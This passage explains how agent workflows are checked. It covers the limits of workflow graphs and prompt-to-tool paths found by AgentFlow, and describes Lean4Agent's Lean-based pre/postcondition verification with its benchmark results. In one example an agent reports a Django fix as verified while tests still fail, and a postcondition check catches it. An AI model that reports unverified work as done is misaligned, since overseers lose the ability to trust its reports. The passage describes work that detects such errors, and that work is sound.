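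The guarantee also depends on a complete graph. A node can contain any Python function, including one with its own loop. In one project that Hou and colleagues examined, the code that calls the model repeats the call until the model's output contains no further web search request, but a workflow graph shows this loop as a single step. Some frameworks also let an agent change its graph during a run, after which the earlier checks no longer apply.

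The more decisions a developer leaves to the model, the less the graph constrains the agent. Many agents are a loop of one model call and one tool step, in which the model chooses each tool. If the tools can read files and send emails, the graph allows any number of these actions in any order. It shows which tools the agent has and whether a person must approve their use, but it shows little about what the agent will do with them.

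An agent's goal is usually written in its prompt. If we change the instructions for `classify` from "approve refunds for faulty goods" to "avoid refunds whenever you can", the agent's goal changes but the graph stays the same. Replacing the model can also change how the agent interprets its instructions, because that depends on the weights the model learned in training. The agent's beliefs depend on those weights and on the context, which is the text the model receives, such as the customer's message and the results of earlier steps. Xavier and colleagues exclude factual accuracy and intent from their analysis for this reason.

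AgentFlow includes prompts as nodes. In 238 of 5,399 projects, it found paths through which text from a prompt can influence what an agent passes to a sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages or changes files. These paths show that a prompt could affect the tool call, but not what the prompt means. Changing an agent's environment and observing whether it adapts could reveal more about its goals, but this would require running the model.

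### Lean4Agent: stating what each step should achieve

One can say more about a model call by assuming something about it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Lean4Agent* using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Their three-layer method starts from workflows written in YAML, a structured text format, so it does not have to extract a graph from Python.

The first layer checks the structure, for instance that no step reads a variable before another step has written it. In the second layer, a language model uses each step's instructions to write preconditions, which must hold before the step, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. Lean then checks that earlier steps and the initial inputs establish every precondition. This check relies on an assumption called *LLMExec*, which states that if a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a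 result that satisfies its postconditions.

For the refund agent, `classify` might have the postcondition "if the next step is `approve`, the goods are faulty". Under *LLMExec*, a later step could rely on this. However, the formula requires only that some suitable result exists, so a proof shows that the steps are compatible, not that every run will succeed.

Some of the conditions concern what information is available to the model at a step, which is similar to the choice of a local state. In one workflow for repairing software, the step `verify_fix` needs evidence from the step that wrote the fix. But every step starts without the earlier conversation, so `verify_fix` does not have the full evidence, and Lean4Agent reports this before the agent runs. In another workflow, for multiple-choice questions, the model is supposed to judge each answer independently, but its context includes its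 judgements of the earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues checked the conditions for 12 workflows by hand. Of the 1,460 conditions, 36 were wrong, mostly because they were too permissive, and correcting them changed none of the verdicts. On each of two benchmarks, the team then ran three workflows that had passed the second layer and three that had failed it, with five models.

| Benchmark | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed |
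|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software repairs | 58.3% solved | 43.5% solved |
| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% correct | 27.5% correct |

The average difference is about 12 percentage points, but each group has only three workflows, and the groups may differ in ways unrelated to verification. Even the workflows that passed verification failed on about 42 per cent of the repairs, so a proof under *LLMExec* is a weak guide to whether a particular run will succeed.

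The third layer therefore examines actual runs. After a run, Lean4Agent compares the state recorded after each step with that step's postconditions. Lean evaluates the precise postconditions, and Python programs test others, such as whether a web address works. Another language model judges those written only in ordinary language.

In a run on a problem from Django, a Python web framework, the agent treated its fix as verified although some tests still failed. The check located the fault in `verify_fix`. A language model then rewrote the instructions to require tracing the whole chain of errors and running the relevant tests, and the agent solved the problem on the next run.

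The check could expose this mistake because the postcondition came from the instructions, not from the agent's behaviour. It compares the agent's conclusions with the facts, so it can catch something like a false belief, but only in the runs it examines and only about matters the postconditions mention. For conditions written in ordinary language, the verdict also depends on a second model, which can be wrong too.
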